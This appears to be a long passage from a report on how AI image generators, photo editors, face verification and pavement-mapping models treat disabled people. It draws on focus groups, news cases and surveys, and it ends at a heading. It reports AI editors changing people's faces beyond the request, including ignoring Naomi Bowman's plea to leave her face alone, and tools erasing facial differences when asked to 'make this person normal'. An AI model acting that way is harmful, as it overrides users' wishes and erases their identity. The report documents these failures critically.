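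Pictures of disabled people do not always need to match the disabled population, though. If they did, most would show no visible disability, and a charity making a poster about accessible buses would have to keep generating images until one showed a wheelchair. The charity has good reason to want a recognisable symbol. But if a children's publisher needs 30 pictures of disabled people, showing a wheelchair in every one would suggest to readers that all disabled people use wheelchairs.

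The share also doesn't measure how the pictures portray wheelchair users. A generator could put wheelchairs in the right proportion of its pictures and still draw every user old, alone and motionless. Disabled viewers might reasonably prefer a generator that draws too many wheelchairs but shows their users racing, teaching and cooking dinner.

A population share is more useful for prompts that do not mention disability. If someone asks for 200 pictures of people waiting for a bus and none includes a wheelchair, a cane or a prosthesis, the generator has left out some of the people who wait for buses. Developers could correct this without deciding what a typical disabled person looks like, because the pictures would include many different people.

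For prompts that do mention disability, a better test may be whether the generator follows further instructions. It should be able to draw a disabled person without a wheelchair, a young woman moving quickly in a wheelchair, or a doctor with a white cane. Researchers could count how often it succeeds without first agreeing on what share of images should show a wheelchair.

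## First-hand accounts from disabled users and AI companies' staff

For *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (2024), Mack and colleagues held eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed AI-generated pictures of disability. The participants noticed that the generators kept producing one simplified image for each disability. They recognised stereotypes they knew from elsewhere in these images and worried that the software would reproduce them. According to Tian and colleagues' summary of the results, the pictures often showed wheelchair users who looked sad or lonely, with little variety in age, gender or race.

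In some pictures the assistive device was more prominent than the person using it. An object detector would miss this problem, because it would list a person and a wheelchair whichever one the picture centred on. The participants also disliked having to word prompts carefully to get enough variety. The prompt "a woman at a desk" can produce a plausible likeness of a woman with two hands, but a one-handed woman has to work out which words the generator will follow.

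Focus groups of about three people can raise objections that researchers had not thought to count, but they cannot show how many disabled people share each objection. Some details are also out of date. Wheelchairs were less dominant in Lichtenberg and colleagues' 2026 test than in the follow-up to the focus groups, where Abdel Magid and colleagues used an older image generator. The newer images still skewed towards older white people.

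Some services now automatically rewrite a user's prompt before generating the picture, as Popular AI explains in *ChatGPT image bias* (2026). Rewriting can add variety without the user having to ask for it, but it can also change a body that the user described exactly.

### Three altered pictures

Jess Smith, who swam for Australia at the Paralympics, has no left arm below the elbow. In *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, Rufo (2025) reported for BBC News that Smith uploaded a full-length photo to ChatGPT that summer to improve her headshot, and specified where her arm ended. Over several prompts, ChatGPT kept producing a woman with either two arms or a metal prosthetic device. In early October, after the BBC raised the problem, Smith tried again and got a picture that matched her body. OpenAI told the BBC it had recently made "meaningful improvements" to its image generator.

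Smith's success may be due to a better model from OpenAI, different wording in her request, or luck, since the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. One success shows that the system can draw her body, but not how reliably it does so.

In her own essay for TIME, *When AI Erased My Disability*, Smith explains why the extra arm mattered to her. She regards her disability as part of her identity and does not want anyone to hide or fix it. She once feared that AI would become too specific, but now wants it to be specific enough to depict her. She would also like generators to show disabled people without being asked.

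Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye, only wanted ChatGPT to blur the background of a photograph. It changed her face and "evened out" her eyes. She explained her eye condition and asked it to leave her face alone, but it still failed. Rufo reports that Bowman laughed at first, but that the result now makes her sad.

A video-call program can blur a background without redrawing the face, by finding the person's outline and blurring everything outside it. An image generator may instead redraw the whole picture, and a redrawn face tends to resemble the faces in the generator's training data. This would explain what happened to Bowman's eyes, though nobody has published a test of her case.

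Rhiannon Morgan, from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too fast and blister easily. It also limits her mobility. When she was 26, the BBC's *Rare skin condition leads to stares and comments from strangers* reported that people in the supermarket had asked whether her condition was contagious. At the time, she hoped that talking about visible disabilities would lead to better representation.

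In 2026, when Morgan was 30, her workplace newsletter ran a photograph in which her skin looked smooth and the redness and hard skin on her hands had gone. "I don't know who that person is," she remembered thinking. Tech Times' *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that someone had apparently used AI to rearrange the pictures, not to change how people looked. The design software company Canva said it does not retouch photos automatically and was investigating. In late October it had not confirmed a cause, so this is not yet a known fault in Canva's software.

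Unrequested retouching also happens to people without a visible difference. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, a journalist describes a picture in which AI was only supposed to add a spotted dog but also whitened her teeth, raised her cheekbones and smoothed her skin. She thought the result still looked like her, whereas Morgan did not recognise herself and said the edit wiped out years of hospital appointments and bullying in seconds.

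Researchers could measure this fault without knowing its cause. They could have each editor blur the backgrounds of many photographs, half of them showing people with facial differences, and calculate how much each face changed. People with facial differences could then judge which changes mattered, because an edit that alters only a few pixels might remove a scar that friends recognise someone by.

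### The BBC Wales test

BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". According to Tech Times, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left other details, such as clothing and hair, unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. When BBC Wales tried a second photograph, Gemini also refused, but ChatGPT and Grok made the change.

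In July 2026 the television presenter Katie Piper, who survived an acid attack in 2008, criticised Grok after people asked it to "make her look normal", as PinkNews reported in *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026).

The instruction did not specify what to change, so the edits show what the three tools treated as abnormal. But because it asked for a change, the test is a poor guide to what happened to Bowman and Morgan. A tool could refuse every request to make someone normal and still smooth their skin when asked only to rearrange a page. Gemini also responded differently to two photographs, so a few attempts cannot establish how a tool usually behaves.

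Nikki Lilly, a presenter with a facial difference, argues in Marie Claire's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance* that using AI to alter someone's appearance erases part of their identity. Her argument is a strong objection to strangers editing Piper's face, but a weaker one when someone wants to cover a scar in their own photograph. An editing tool usually cannot determine whose photograph it is.

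### Why a chatbot's explanation is not evidence

Smith asked ChatGPT why it could not draw her, and it replied that it did not have enough data. That may be correct, but ChatGPT's reply is not evidence for it. There is good evidence of a shortage in the image collections that researchers have examined, where residual limbs are rare.

A chatbot explains its own failure the same way it answers any other question, by generating words that plausibly follow. It normally cannot search its training images or trace the calculations that added a forearm to Smith's picture. The forearm could also have appeared because the service dropped the mention of a missing forearm when it rewrote her prompt, or because the generator handled the word "missing" badly despite having learned plenty about residual limbs. Reading the rewritten prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities.

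*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 people about their work on generative AI. One of them, a research engineer, noticed that a very early version of one model showed too many people with cerebral palsy and too many wheelchair users, and he traced the problem to particular training data. He never tried to fix it because changing the data's effect on the model was complicated.

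### How disability problems surfaced inside one company

All 25 participants worked for the same large technology company. Moharana and five colleagues do not name it, but they say that they all worked there too, and five of the six give Google as their affiliation. They chose the participants from 81 people who had completed a screening questionnaire. The 25 included data scientists, product managers and safety analysts, who check products for harmful output. Seven identified as disabled, and 12 had worked on accessibility. In hour-long interviews, each participant described up to three projects and any disability issues that had come up.

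Problems often surfaced because an employee happened to notice them. A safety analyst saw an image model give a disabled person an extra hand, a fault the analyst had not seen in pictures of other people. Another employee took a sign language class by video and had to turn off a feature that zooms in on the speaker's face, which suited people who speak aloud but cropped out the hands.

A data scientist found some recordings in a speech dataset unintelligible, and a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody confirmed this or had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. Another data scientist pointed out that people who cannot use a voice product cannot give feedback on it either. A company that relies on users' complaints may therefore receive the fewest reports about its most serious failures.

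### Who was responsible, and why fixes stalled

The company reviewed its products under two sets of rules. The accessibility rules were detailed but generally written for conventional apps and websites, so they dealt with faults such as missing captions. The "responsible AI" rules covered harmful output more broadly, and the people applying them concentrated on race and gender, and sometimes age. If an image model drew every disabled person as an angry old man in a wheelchair, it was often unclear which rules applied, and the company generally had no procedure for deciding.

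The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team wanted to launch a tool that would answer blind people's questions about images, with a safety filter to block sexual content. The filter would have kept blind users from getting descriptions of sexual images that sighted users could see. A safety analyst thought the company should make an exception to its responsible AI policy.

Even when staff agreed that something was wrong, they disagreed about who should fix it. One team might build a product on another team's model and supply it to outside customers, so each of the three groups could blame another. A manager described software and hardware teams passing an accessibility fault back and forth, neither wanting to deal with it. Another manager said every accessibility research project came back to the question of who would pay for it.

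Reorganisations and layoffs removed the experts staff had relied on. Finding disabled participants was also difficult. One team aimed for 10% disabled participants, which meant two people in a study of 20, whatever their disabilities. When an image model produced bad pictures of people with limb differences, staff considered consulting colleagues with prosthetic limbs but could not identify a group. The company's standard screening questions were too general to help.

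Rules meant to protect disabled people also caused delays. A researcher wanted to study how people who use assistive technology get IT support, but the approval process took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities before it ended.

Some progress depended on volunteers. One manager spent six months doing accessibility work that nobody had assigned to her, until the company funded it. Staff also volunteered to test new models for faults, and a network of disabled employees collected feedback and took it to senior managers.

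Executives responded to the "curb cut" argument that improvements for disabled people also help others, as kerb ramps built for wheelchair users help people with prams. The argument works well for captions, which many hearing people use. It is harder to claim that most customers will benefit when an image model draws residual limbs correctly, so a company that funds only widely useful improvements may never fix how its model draws them.

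These interviews show how a fault can survive after someone has found it, which no test of a finished model could reveal. They do not show how often this happens. Moharana and colleagues usually spoke to one person per team, so they seldom heard the other side of a dispute. They also advertised the study partly through accessibility discussion groups, and one participant said she had signed up to make it clear that the company needed to do better. The company was changing its responsible AI rules at the time, so its procedures may now be different. Two of the researchers, Bennett and Kane, had also worked on the focus groups with Mack, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

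### Face verification and facial differences

Face verification checks whether the person in front of a camera is the person in a stored photograph. The software finds the face and often prompts the person to blink or move to show that they are not a picture. It then converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for the stored photograph. If the two lists are similar enough, the software accepts the person.

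Systems built around a default face can fail at each of these steps. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, a 2024 survey by the campaign group Face Equality International, includes someone whose new phone kept asking them to lift their chin and never registered their small, receding jaw. According to Interface, a website with articles on facial difference, people with scarring or Moebius syndrome, which weakens the muscles of the face, may have trouble with blink tests. Another person expected border gates to stop recognising them as their passport aged, because their face was changing faster than most people's.

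The survey covered 60 people with conditions including burns, birthmarks and facial paralysis. The table shows how often each technology worked for those who had tried it. It leaves out the answers "sometimes" and "usually".

| Technology | Never worked | Worked occasionally | Always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| Bank and other secure apps | 14% | 4% | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | 19% |
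| Sorting photos by person | 4% | 11% | 25% |

These figures are not reliable estimates of failure rates for everyone with a facial difference. Face Equality International and its partners advertised the survey on social media, where people who had had trouble were probably more likely to respond. The survey had no comparison group, and e-gates also reject travellers without facial differences. The samples were also small. If 28 people had tried a secure app, which would fit the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for "never worked" would be about 6% to 31%.

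The answers do suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. People whose condition affects how their face moves may have had more trouble, possibly because of the blink tests. Those who rated their difference as barely noticeable also reported failures. One person's phone, however, sorted photos of them more accurately than photos of other people, probably because of their birthmark. A distinctive face may be easier to match once the software has found it.

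The comments show that the consequences of a rejection vary widely. One person had a job offer that depended on a criminal record check, but identity apps would not accept their face as real, and they said this was affecting their income. Another could not register with an online health service and found no human to help. In a false rejection rate, each of these failures would count the same as a phone that did not unlock at the first attempt.

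Referring people to a human instead may also cause problems. One traveller dreaded e-gates because a rejection meant speaking to a border officer, who would probably comment on their face. They asked friends to go through after them so they would not be left alone. Measuring only the delay would miss most of what this traveller described.

Social media platforms can also treat a facial difference as offensive. Of the respondents who had tried to post pictures of their faces, 32% had difficulties, including content warnings. Interface reports that platforms have blurred people's photographs and marked them as sensitive, graphic or violent.

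### People who would rather not be depicted or recognised

Most of the people in Face Equality International's survey wanted technology that worked for them, and 88% would choose a device that had been tested with facial differences. Some also wanted fewer cameras. One person, who had previously avoided mirrors, hated self-checkouts that display the shopper's face and would shop only online if there were no other tills. More accurate facial recognition would not solve this problem, because the checkout would still display their face.

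Another respondent reversed their image on video calls and tilted the screen so that colleagues saw less of the affected side. Someone with burns felt exposed by having a photograph on so many services, but did not want a filter to blur the burns. People can want control over when others see their face without wanting software to correct it.

One person had given up on face recognition in banking apps and could not use fingerprint readers. They dreaded the day when banks would offer no other way to log in. Keeping passwords would help immediately, and would also suit people who do not want a bank to scan their face. Better face recognition might eventually help too.

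Smith wanted an accurate picture of herself from an image generator and could not get one. Piper objected to having no say in what strangers did with her photograph. A generator that drew her scars accurately would not have changed that, and it might have helped the strangers make more convincing fakes.

Using AI does not imply consent to everything it does. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people about trust, privacy and identity, and titled their paper *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*. Someone might rely on a chatbot every day and still refuse to give its developer photographs of their face for training. A company that wants such photographs can ask for them separately and let people who refuse keep using the product.

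## Survey evidence on differences among mobility-aid users

A developer who discovers that a product assumes a non-disabled user could make the default user disabled instead, as building standards did long before AI. US accessibility guidelines set aside a floor space of 30 by 48 inches for a wheelchair, and the U.S. Access Board's *Annotated Bibliography* traces the guidelines largely to body measurements from the 1960s and 1970s. Later measurements of people in their own wheelchairs, reproduced on the accessibility website Corada, suggest a minimum of 31 by 54 inches for manual wheelchairs, so the space in the guidelines can be too short for some users.

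Digital maps often have a similar default because they give each place a single accessibility label. The disability scholar Aimi Hamraie noted in *Mapping Access* (2018) that Google Maps began letting people add wheelchair-access information to business listings in July 2017. Such a label may help wheelchair users, but most people with a mobility aid use something else.

### The survey of five mobility aids

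In *Accessibility for Whom?*, Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that about 4.7 million US adults used a cane, crutches or a walker in 2022, and 1.7 million used a wheelchair. To study how the type of mobility aid affects which obstacles people can get past, they recruited participants for about two months through disability organisations, social media and word of mouth. They paid participants $10 for a survey that took a median of 24.5 minutes.

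The payment probably attracted fraud. The team rejected 5,239 sign-ups based on duplicate internet addresses and applicants' descriptions of a test picture. They then discarded 68 completed surveys for reasons such as implausible speed or answers that seemed AI-generated. That left 190 responses from 144 people, 34 of whom answered for more than one aid.

Respondents looked at 52 photographs of pavements, each with a red dot on a barrier, and answered yes, no or unsure to whether they felt confident of passing it with their aid. The photographs came from Project Sidewalk, a research project in which volunteers label kerb ramps, obstacles and damaged surfaces in street-level images. Respondents also ranked nine types of barrier from hardest to easiest. The table leaves out 12 responses about other aids, such as crutches.

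| Mobility aid | Responses | Barriers judged impassable | Rank of missing kerb ramps | Rank of steep slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cane | 53 | 28% | 6th | 1st |
| Walker | 32 | 42% | 1st | 6th |
| Mobility scooter | 22 | 46% | 1st | 5th |
| Manual wheelchair | 37 | 40% | 1st | 2nd |
| Motorised wheelchair | 34 | 43% | 1st | 4th |

No single default disabled user would represent all five groups. A map designed around motorised wheelchairs would give most weight to missing kerb ramps and less to steep slopes, the worst barrier for cane users. It might also show a cracked, diagonal kerb ramp as usable, although only 23% of scooter users felt confident they could pass it.

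The groups agreed much more when they compared photographs of the same type of barrier. All five ranked six pictures of poles and fire hydrants in nearly the same order, and the team found no significant differences for the other types either. A city deciding which pole to move first might therefore get a similar answer from any group. But the groups differed on whether a particular pole would stop them, which is what someone planning a journey needs to know.

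The respondents were younger and more active than many people who use these aids. Two in five were under 35, only five were 75 or older, and 74% went out at least four times a week. People who stay at home because their street is impassable would be especially hard to reach through a survey like this.

Li and colleagues used the answers to build a route planner with a separate profile for each aid. It makes a stretch of pavement count as longer if it contains barriers:

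adjusted length = length × (1 + 0.1 × *C* × number of barriers)

Here *C* is the share of the group's answers about that type of barrier that were "no" or "unsure". For motorised wheelchairs and missing kerb ramps, *C* is 0.8. A 10-metre crossing with one missing ramp would count as 10.8 metres, and the planner would prefer it to a detour that adds one metre. Because the formula averages over the group, it treats a barrier that stops many people completely as a slight inconvenience for everyone. In the team's example, the route for motorised wheelchairs avoided every missing ramp, but the formula does not guarantee this.

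### Disagreement among people with the same aid

*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the survey to see how well a person's mobility aid predicts their answers. It used the 50 photographs that could be matched to Project Sidewalk's records, which gave 8,883 judgements by 135 people. Across all 52 photographs and five aids, at least 80% of the people with a given aid agreed about a given photograph in only 36 of 260 combinations. A single answer for "cane users" hides the same kind of variation that makes group-fairness tests poorly suited to disability.

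Some of this disagreement may be noise. The survey showed each photograph only once per aid, so it did not measure how often people would change their answers if asked again, and any undetected fraudulent respondents would have added to the disagreement. But much of it was systematic. Among cane and walker users, a person's general tendency to say yes or no explained 27% of the variation in answers, while the photograph explained only 14% for cane users and 18% for walker users.

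Two people who use the same type of cane may differ in strength, balance and confidence. In *In-Context Learning to Assess Built Environment Impacts on Perceived Neighborhood Walkability*, Liang, Kua and colleagues (2026) studied 257 older adults in Singapore who had knee arthritis or a history of falls. Fear of falling was among the best single predictors of how walkable they found their neighbourhood. The evidence is weak, because the study's model put only 56% of the test participants in the correct third of the walkability scores, compared with about 33% for guessing.

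The same person can also need different defaults on different days. A pilot participant in Li and colleagues' study could mount a kerb in a manual wheelchair by doing a wheelie, but thought this might be impossible in a motorised one.

### How PassCal predicts one person's answers

Maia and colleagues built PassCal, a program that predicts how a person would judge a new photograph, using a few of their answers about other photographs. It starts with a description of the scene that is the same for everyone. A detector trained on 14,893 Project Sidewalk labels estimates ten properties, including the type of barrier, its severity and whether the pavement is narrow.

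PassCal also prompts Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, with the photograph and a question about whether someone with a mobility aid could pass. It then takes the list of numbers inside the model at the point where the answer would begin, rather than the answer itself, and condenses the list to 16 numbers. These may capture details that the ten properties miss.

During training, each aid gets its own group weights, one for each of the 26 numbers. PassCal then adds personal weights, which apply only to the ten named properties:

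score = sum of (group weight × scene number) + sum of (personal weight × property)

A higher score means the person is more likely to say yes. Two cut-offs for each aid, *a* and *b*, turn the score into probabilities. With σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), the formulas are

P(no) = σ(*a* − score)

P(no or unsure) = σ(*b* − score)

Suppose the cut-offs are −0.5 and 0.5, and the group weights give a photograph of a missing kerb ramp a score of 1. The probabilities are then 18% for no, 20% for unsure and 62% for yes. If a woman's earlier answers suggest that missing ramps trouble her more than they trouble most people who use the same aid, her personal weight might lower the score to 0. The probabilities would then be 38% for no, 24% for unsure and 38% for yes.

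The last step adjusts for response style, since two people who find a pavement equally difficult may answer differently. PassCal raises each probability to a power β, multiplies it by e^*o*, and rescales the results to add to 1. A β above 1 makes the prediction more confident. The offset *o* makes a particular answer more or less likely. If the woman rarely says "unsure", her offsets might be −1 for that answer and 0.5 for each of the others. With β at 1, her probabilities would become about 47% for no, 7% for unsure and 47% for yes.

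Eight answers are too few to estimate all these personal numbers without constraints, so training penalises departures from the group's values. When a person has given no answers, PassCal uses the group prediction. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser for one person similarly starts with a model trained on many people's speech and adjusts it to that person's.

### What eight answers add

Maia and colleagues measured PassCal with the Brier score. Each possible answer counts as 1 if the person gave it and 0 if they did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the predicted probabilities.

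If a program predicts 60% yes, 10% unsure and 30% no, and the person says yes, the score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.26

If the person says no, the score is 0.6² + 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.86. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

The team tested PassCal on people and photographs left out of the group model's training. The table compares its average score with those of other methods, and lower scores are better.

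| Basis of the prediction | No answers | 8 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and response style, without the photograph | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| The person's answers, without a group model | – | 0.550 | 0.521 |
| PassCal | 0.550 | 0.479 | 0.457 |
| Other people's answers about the same photograph | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Other people's answers, adjusted for the person's strictness | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.437 |

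The fourth row predicts a person's answer about a place from the answers that 18 to 42 other people with the same aid gave about it. PassCal predicted individuals better using just eight of the person's own answers about other photographs, which is good evidence for personal defaults over group ones.

The group's judgements are still a useful starting point. A model fitted only to one person's eight answers did no better than PassCal did with no answers. The best results in the table came from combining other people's judgements of the place with a correction for the individual. Users of motorised wheelchairs and scooters also agreed more with their groups, and PassCal needed 20 of their answers to do better than the group's judgements.

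Most of the improvement came from strictness, a single number for how readily each person says no, which accounted for 0.057 of the 0.070 reduction from eight answers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the groups ranked barriers in nearly the same order, since people can agree about which pavements are worse and still differ about which ones they can manage. But strictness may reflect caution as well as ability, and someone who clicked "yes" throughout to collect the $10 would also appear to have a stable personal preference.

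Predictions improved for 68% of people. The gain was largest for those whose answers differed most from their group's, whom a group default serves worst.

Maia and colleagues also tried putting the eight photographs and answers directly into Qwen3-VL's prompt. Even after they corrected its poorly calibrated probabilities, it scored 0.562, worse than PassCal with no answers. Twenty answers improved this only to 0.546, and a larger version of the model did no better with eight answers. They tested prompting only with Qwen3-VL, so a stronger model might make better use of the examples.

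People may still like prompt-based personalisation. *Accessibility Scout* reports a test in which ten people each spent about an hour correcting a language model's lists of barriers in photographs. In a blind comparison, they rated the barriers that appeared only in their personalised lists 4.68 out of 7 for usefulness, against 3.35 for those that appeared only in generic lists. One participant saw little value in personalisation because she also wanted to know about barriers that might affect her visitors. The usefulness ratings do not show whether the model could predict which places participants could use.

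### "Passable", "blocked" or "depends on you"

PassCal labels a scene "passable" if its probability of yes is high enough, "blocked" if its probability of no is high enough, and "depends on you" otherwise. With each kind of error limited to 5%, it labelled 27% of scenes "passable" or "blocked" before the person had answered any questions, and 42% after eight answers.

To set the threshold for "passable", the team uses a separate group of people whose answers they know. For each person, they calculate the share of all scenes that PassCal would label passable but the person would not. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

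(*n* × average error + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

where *n* is the number of people. A theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) guarantees that the expected error for a new person will then be no more than 5%, provided that person is comparable to the people who set the threshold. The formula also shows why small groups are a problem. Even with no errors at all, it needs at least 19 people, and only 22 scooter users took part in the whole survey.

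The 5% limit applies to wrong "passable" labels as a share of all scenes, not of the scenes labelled passable. If PassCal labels 20 of 100 scenes passable and five of those labels are wrong, it stays within the limit even though a quarter of its "passable" labels are wrong. In the team's test, 3.5% of all scenes were wrongly labelled passable, but 13.6% of the "passable" labels were wrong. For scooter users, 29% of the "passable" labels were wrong.

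The guarantee is also an average over people, so one person could get far more wrong labels than another. It covers new people on the same set of photographs, but not new streets. "Blocked" has its own 5% limit, although a wrong "blocked" may send someone on a detour while a wrong "passable" could leave them stranded at a kerb. "Unsure" does not count as an error for either label. Maia and colleagues state that PassCal is not a navigation safety system. They suggest using it to find possible self-driving car pick-up points for the passenger to confirm.

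### Photographs instead of journeys

The respondents judged the barriers from photographs, and nobody checked whether they could actually pass them. A photograph leaves out information that someone on the street would have. For example, one of Li and colleagues' pilot participants said that getting past a bin would depend on whether it was light enough to push aside.

*Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?* (Wang, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models' wheelchair-access scores for Google Street View images with recordings from a phone attached to a wheelchair, which showed where it slowed or stopped. The comparison covered 407 places on a Florida university campus. The best model's scores correlated at −0.54 with the time spent at each place, explaining about 29% of the variation. The models had trouble with subtle surface damage and temporary obstructions. A researcher pushed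 a non-disabled person in the wheelchair, so the recordings may not show where a wheelchair user would have struggled.

The test was also narrow, using only fifty photographs. Only six showed a missing kerb ramp, the barrier that four of the five groups ranked hardest. PassCal's detector correctly identified two of the six, and personalising the answers cannot correct for barriers that the detector misses.

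Li and colleagues excluded screen-reader users from the survey because the questions depended on photographs. They also did not make prosthesis users a main group, because prostheses vary so much from person to person. A map with five default profiles for disabled people would still have none for these users.

### The work of answering questions

Maia and colleagues estimate that the 8,883 judgements took about 56 hours, or 23 seconds each. Eight answers would take about three minutes, much less work than recording hours of speech. But someone who uses a cane on some days and a wheelchair on others would need to give two sets of answers, and someone whose condition changes would have to update their answers.

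The answers also reveal a person's mobility aid and what they can manage, so Maia and colleagues recommend keeping the personal settings on the user's own device. A map could make the questions optional and use the group's prediction for anyone who skips them.

### Whether personal maps let cities avoid repairs

A personalised route can take someone round a missing kerb ramp, but it doesn't get the ramp built. Hamraie makes this objection to accessibility apps in *A Smart City Is an Accessible City* (2018), arguing that they usually record a city's condition without adding pressure to improve it. Such apps could even reduce that pressure. If a city repairs pavements mainly in response to complaints, and an app steers wheelchair users away from the worst streets, fewer people may complain about those streets.

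A city still has legal duties even where there is a good detour. Crosscut's *Seattle's got terrible sidewalks. You can help fix them* (2019) reports that Seattle settled a lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing to fix or install 22,500 kerb ramps by 2035.

The data behind a personal map can also support repairs. According to Project Sidewalk, after residents had mapped Newberg, Oregon, the council set up a pavement renovation programme with $50,000 for immediate work. Li and colleagues suggest using their survey to find the repairs that would help the most mobility-aid users. None of these studies measured whether personalised routes would make a city more or less likely to make repairs.

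Everyone uses the same kerbs, so a city cannot personalise them. In Berkeley, California, activists once cut their own kerb ramps for wheelchair users, and some blind people objected that this made the streets less predictable. Hamraie recounts that activists with different disabilities later worked together on a design with raised yellow bumps, which lets wheelchairs through and warns people with canes that the slope is about to change.

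## Trials of design remedies

The bumpy kerb ramp came from people with different disabilities working together on an object they all had to share. Designers can also make software that adapts to each user. The older traditions of participatory design and ability-based design develop these two ideas respectively.

In 2011, Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues at the University of Washington set out ability-based design, in which a team starts from what each person can do and makes the system adapt. More often, teams build for a typical user and add an accessibility mode that everyone else has to find and learn. An ability-based phone might prompt someone with a tremor to tap a few targets, measure how far the taps stray and enlarge its buttons to match. This works without a diagnosis, and the phone can measure again on a day when the tremor is worse. Calibrating a pavement map to each person follows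 the same principle.

Participatory design grew out of efforts by Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s to give workers a say in the computers arriving at their workplaces. In this approach, a team shares its decisions with the people affected, including what to build and what counts as success. Most AI projects, however, only consult those people, often on a single question about preferences or an interface, according to a review cited in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026).

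A team can follow either approach and neglect the other. It might measure tremors precisely for a product that disabled people never wanted, or consult them for months and then build one fixed design. Ability-based design is awkward to apply to image generators, because a picture of "a blind teacher" has no single user whose body it should match, so somebody has to decide what it should show.

### How three organisations defined good representation

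Thieme and colleagues, who all worked for Microsoft or the organisations involved, spent three months helping disabled people make that decision. The three organisations represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Microsoft had reviewed images from 662 prompts and found especially high error rates for these two kinds of disability. Each organisation was paid for its time and had a lead who worked on the project three days a week.

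The researchers had found that questions about values produced vague answers, such as "independence". They therefore asked each lead to choose about ten photographs and explain what was good about them. The leads then arranged pictures into an imaginary magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which made them set priorities. They took the results to their members.

All three organisations chose work as a theme but wanted to show different things. The American lead wanted pictures of people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs. The lead for people of short stature in Kenya wanted leaders, such as a politician, as well as bartenders and tea pickers. The lead for people with vision impairments chose a blind DJ and a photographer. He also wanted pictures of Braille devices to include the user's hands, because many existing pictures do not show how a person uses the device.

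Members also disagreed. Blind people at a workshop in Nairobi worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes, but did not want to leave rural people out. The lead had assumed that people with vision impairments did not farm until he consulted people in the countryside and met several blind farmers. He then added farming to the collection.

The American lead said she would feel validated if some generated images still showed people staring at someone with dwarfism, because that happens. A developer who filtered out every negative scene would remove these realistic images too.

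The consultations had gaps. Everyone at the Nairobi workshop lived in the city, and the American organisation consulted only board members and committee chairs. An organisation can speak for its members with more authority than a technology company can, but many disabled people do not belong to one.

### What the dataset tool did

Each lead used a program called the Community Library Creator to turn these ideas into a collection of 400 photographs. The suggested structure was five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 pictures, so that no subject would dominate a model trained on the collection.

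The researchers relaxed the rule of five themes with 20 pictures each because some subjects did not fit it. Graduation needed fewer pictures than work, and 20 pictures could not cover Kenya's 42 tribes or the roughly 400 types of dwarfism. The organisation for people with vision impairments finished with seven pictures of the digital economy and 13 of farming, and the American organisation used three themes.

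Labelling also caused problems. When the researchers asked the leads to draw boxes around whatever was important in a picture, the leads were unsure what an AI system needed and marked things like wall clocks. The researchers then limited them to five boxes per picture, for people, animals and objects that mattered to the community. The labels became more relevant but were still inconsistent. One lead marked a footstool in some pictures and missed it in others, although a footstool can be an assistive device for someone of short stature.

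Written descriptions worked better. Each lead explained why a picture was good, and GPT-4o turned the explanation and the picture into a prompt. The leads also chose their own terms, using "people of short stature" in Kenya and "people with dwarfism" in the United States. When members asked who would decide how to describe their donated photographs, the American lead could say that she would.

### Training a model to predict a community's ratings

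The leads then rated images that three generators had made from these prompts, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One image showed a person of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. One lead thought the person looked like a child in uniform and that the stool was dangerous, because the stools she knew fold up and have a second step.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how Microsoft researchers and others used the ratings to train a separate model for each organisation. Each model, called a community scorer, predicts the rating the lead would give a picture, based on the picture and its prompt. On pictures left out of training, the scorers' predictions matched the leads' ratings significantly better than CLIP scores and the outputs of general-purpose vision-language models did. The scorers are useful because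 common metrics can give a low score to an accurate picture of an assistive device and a high score to a wrong one, such as a Braille display that looks like paper.

The researchers found that a scorer needed about 300 ratings. One organisation supplied fewer, and its scorer was unreliable. Each scorer also learned from only one person, the lead. The researchers defend this choice by saying that the lead had already consulted the community and had the authority to speak for it. But they tested the scorer against the same lead's ratings, so the results cannot show whether other members would agree. Asking 20 other members to rate the same pictures would help settle that.

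To spare the leads, the researchers removed the most offensive images, including those with deformed bodies, before the rating task. The scorers therefore had no examples of some of the worst mistakes, and the researchers warn against using the scorers to detect extreme harms. A filter built on a scorer might let through a picture of someone with three arms.

A scorer can choose among pictures but cannot improve the generator. If a generator drew a person with dwarfism correctly one time in ten, a perfect scorer choosing from four independent pictures would find a correct one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the generator succeeded one time in a hundred, the scorer would find one 4% of the time. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how best to use the photographs to improve a generator.

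### The Ottobock collection

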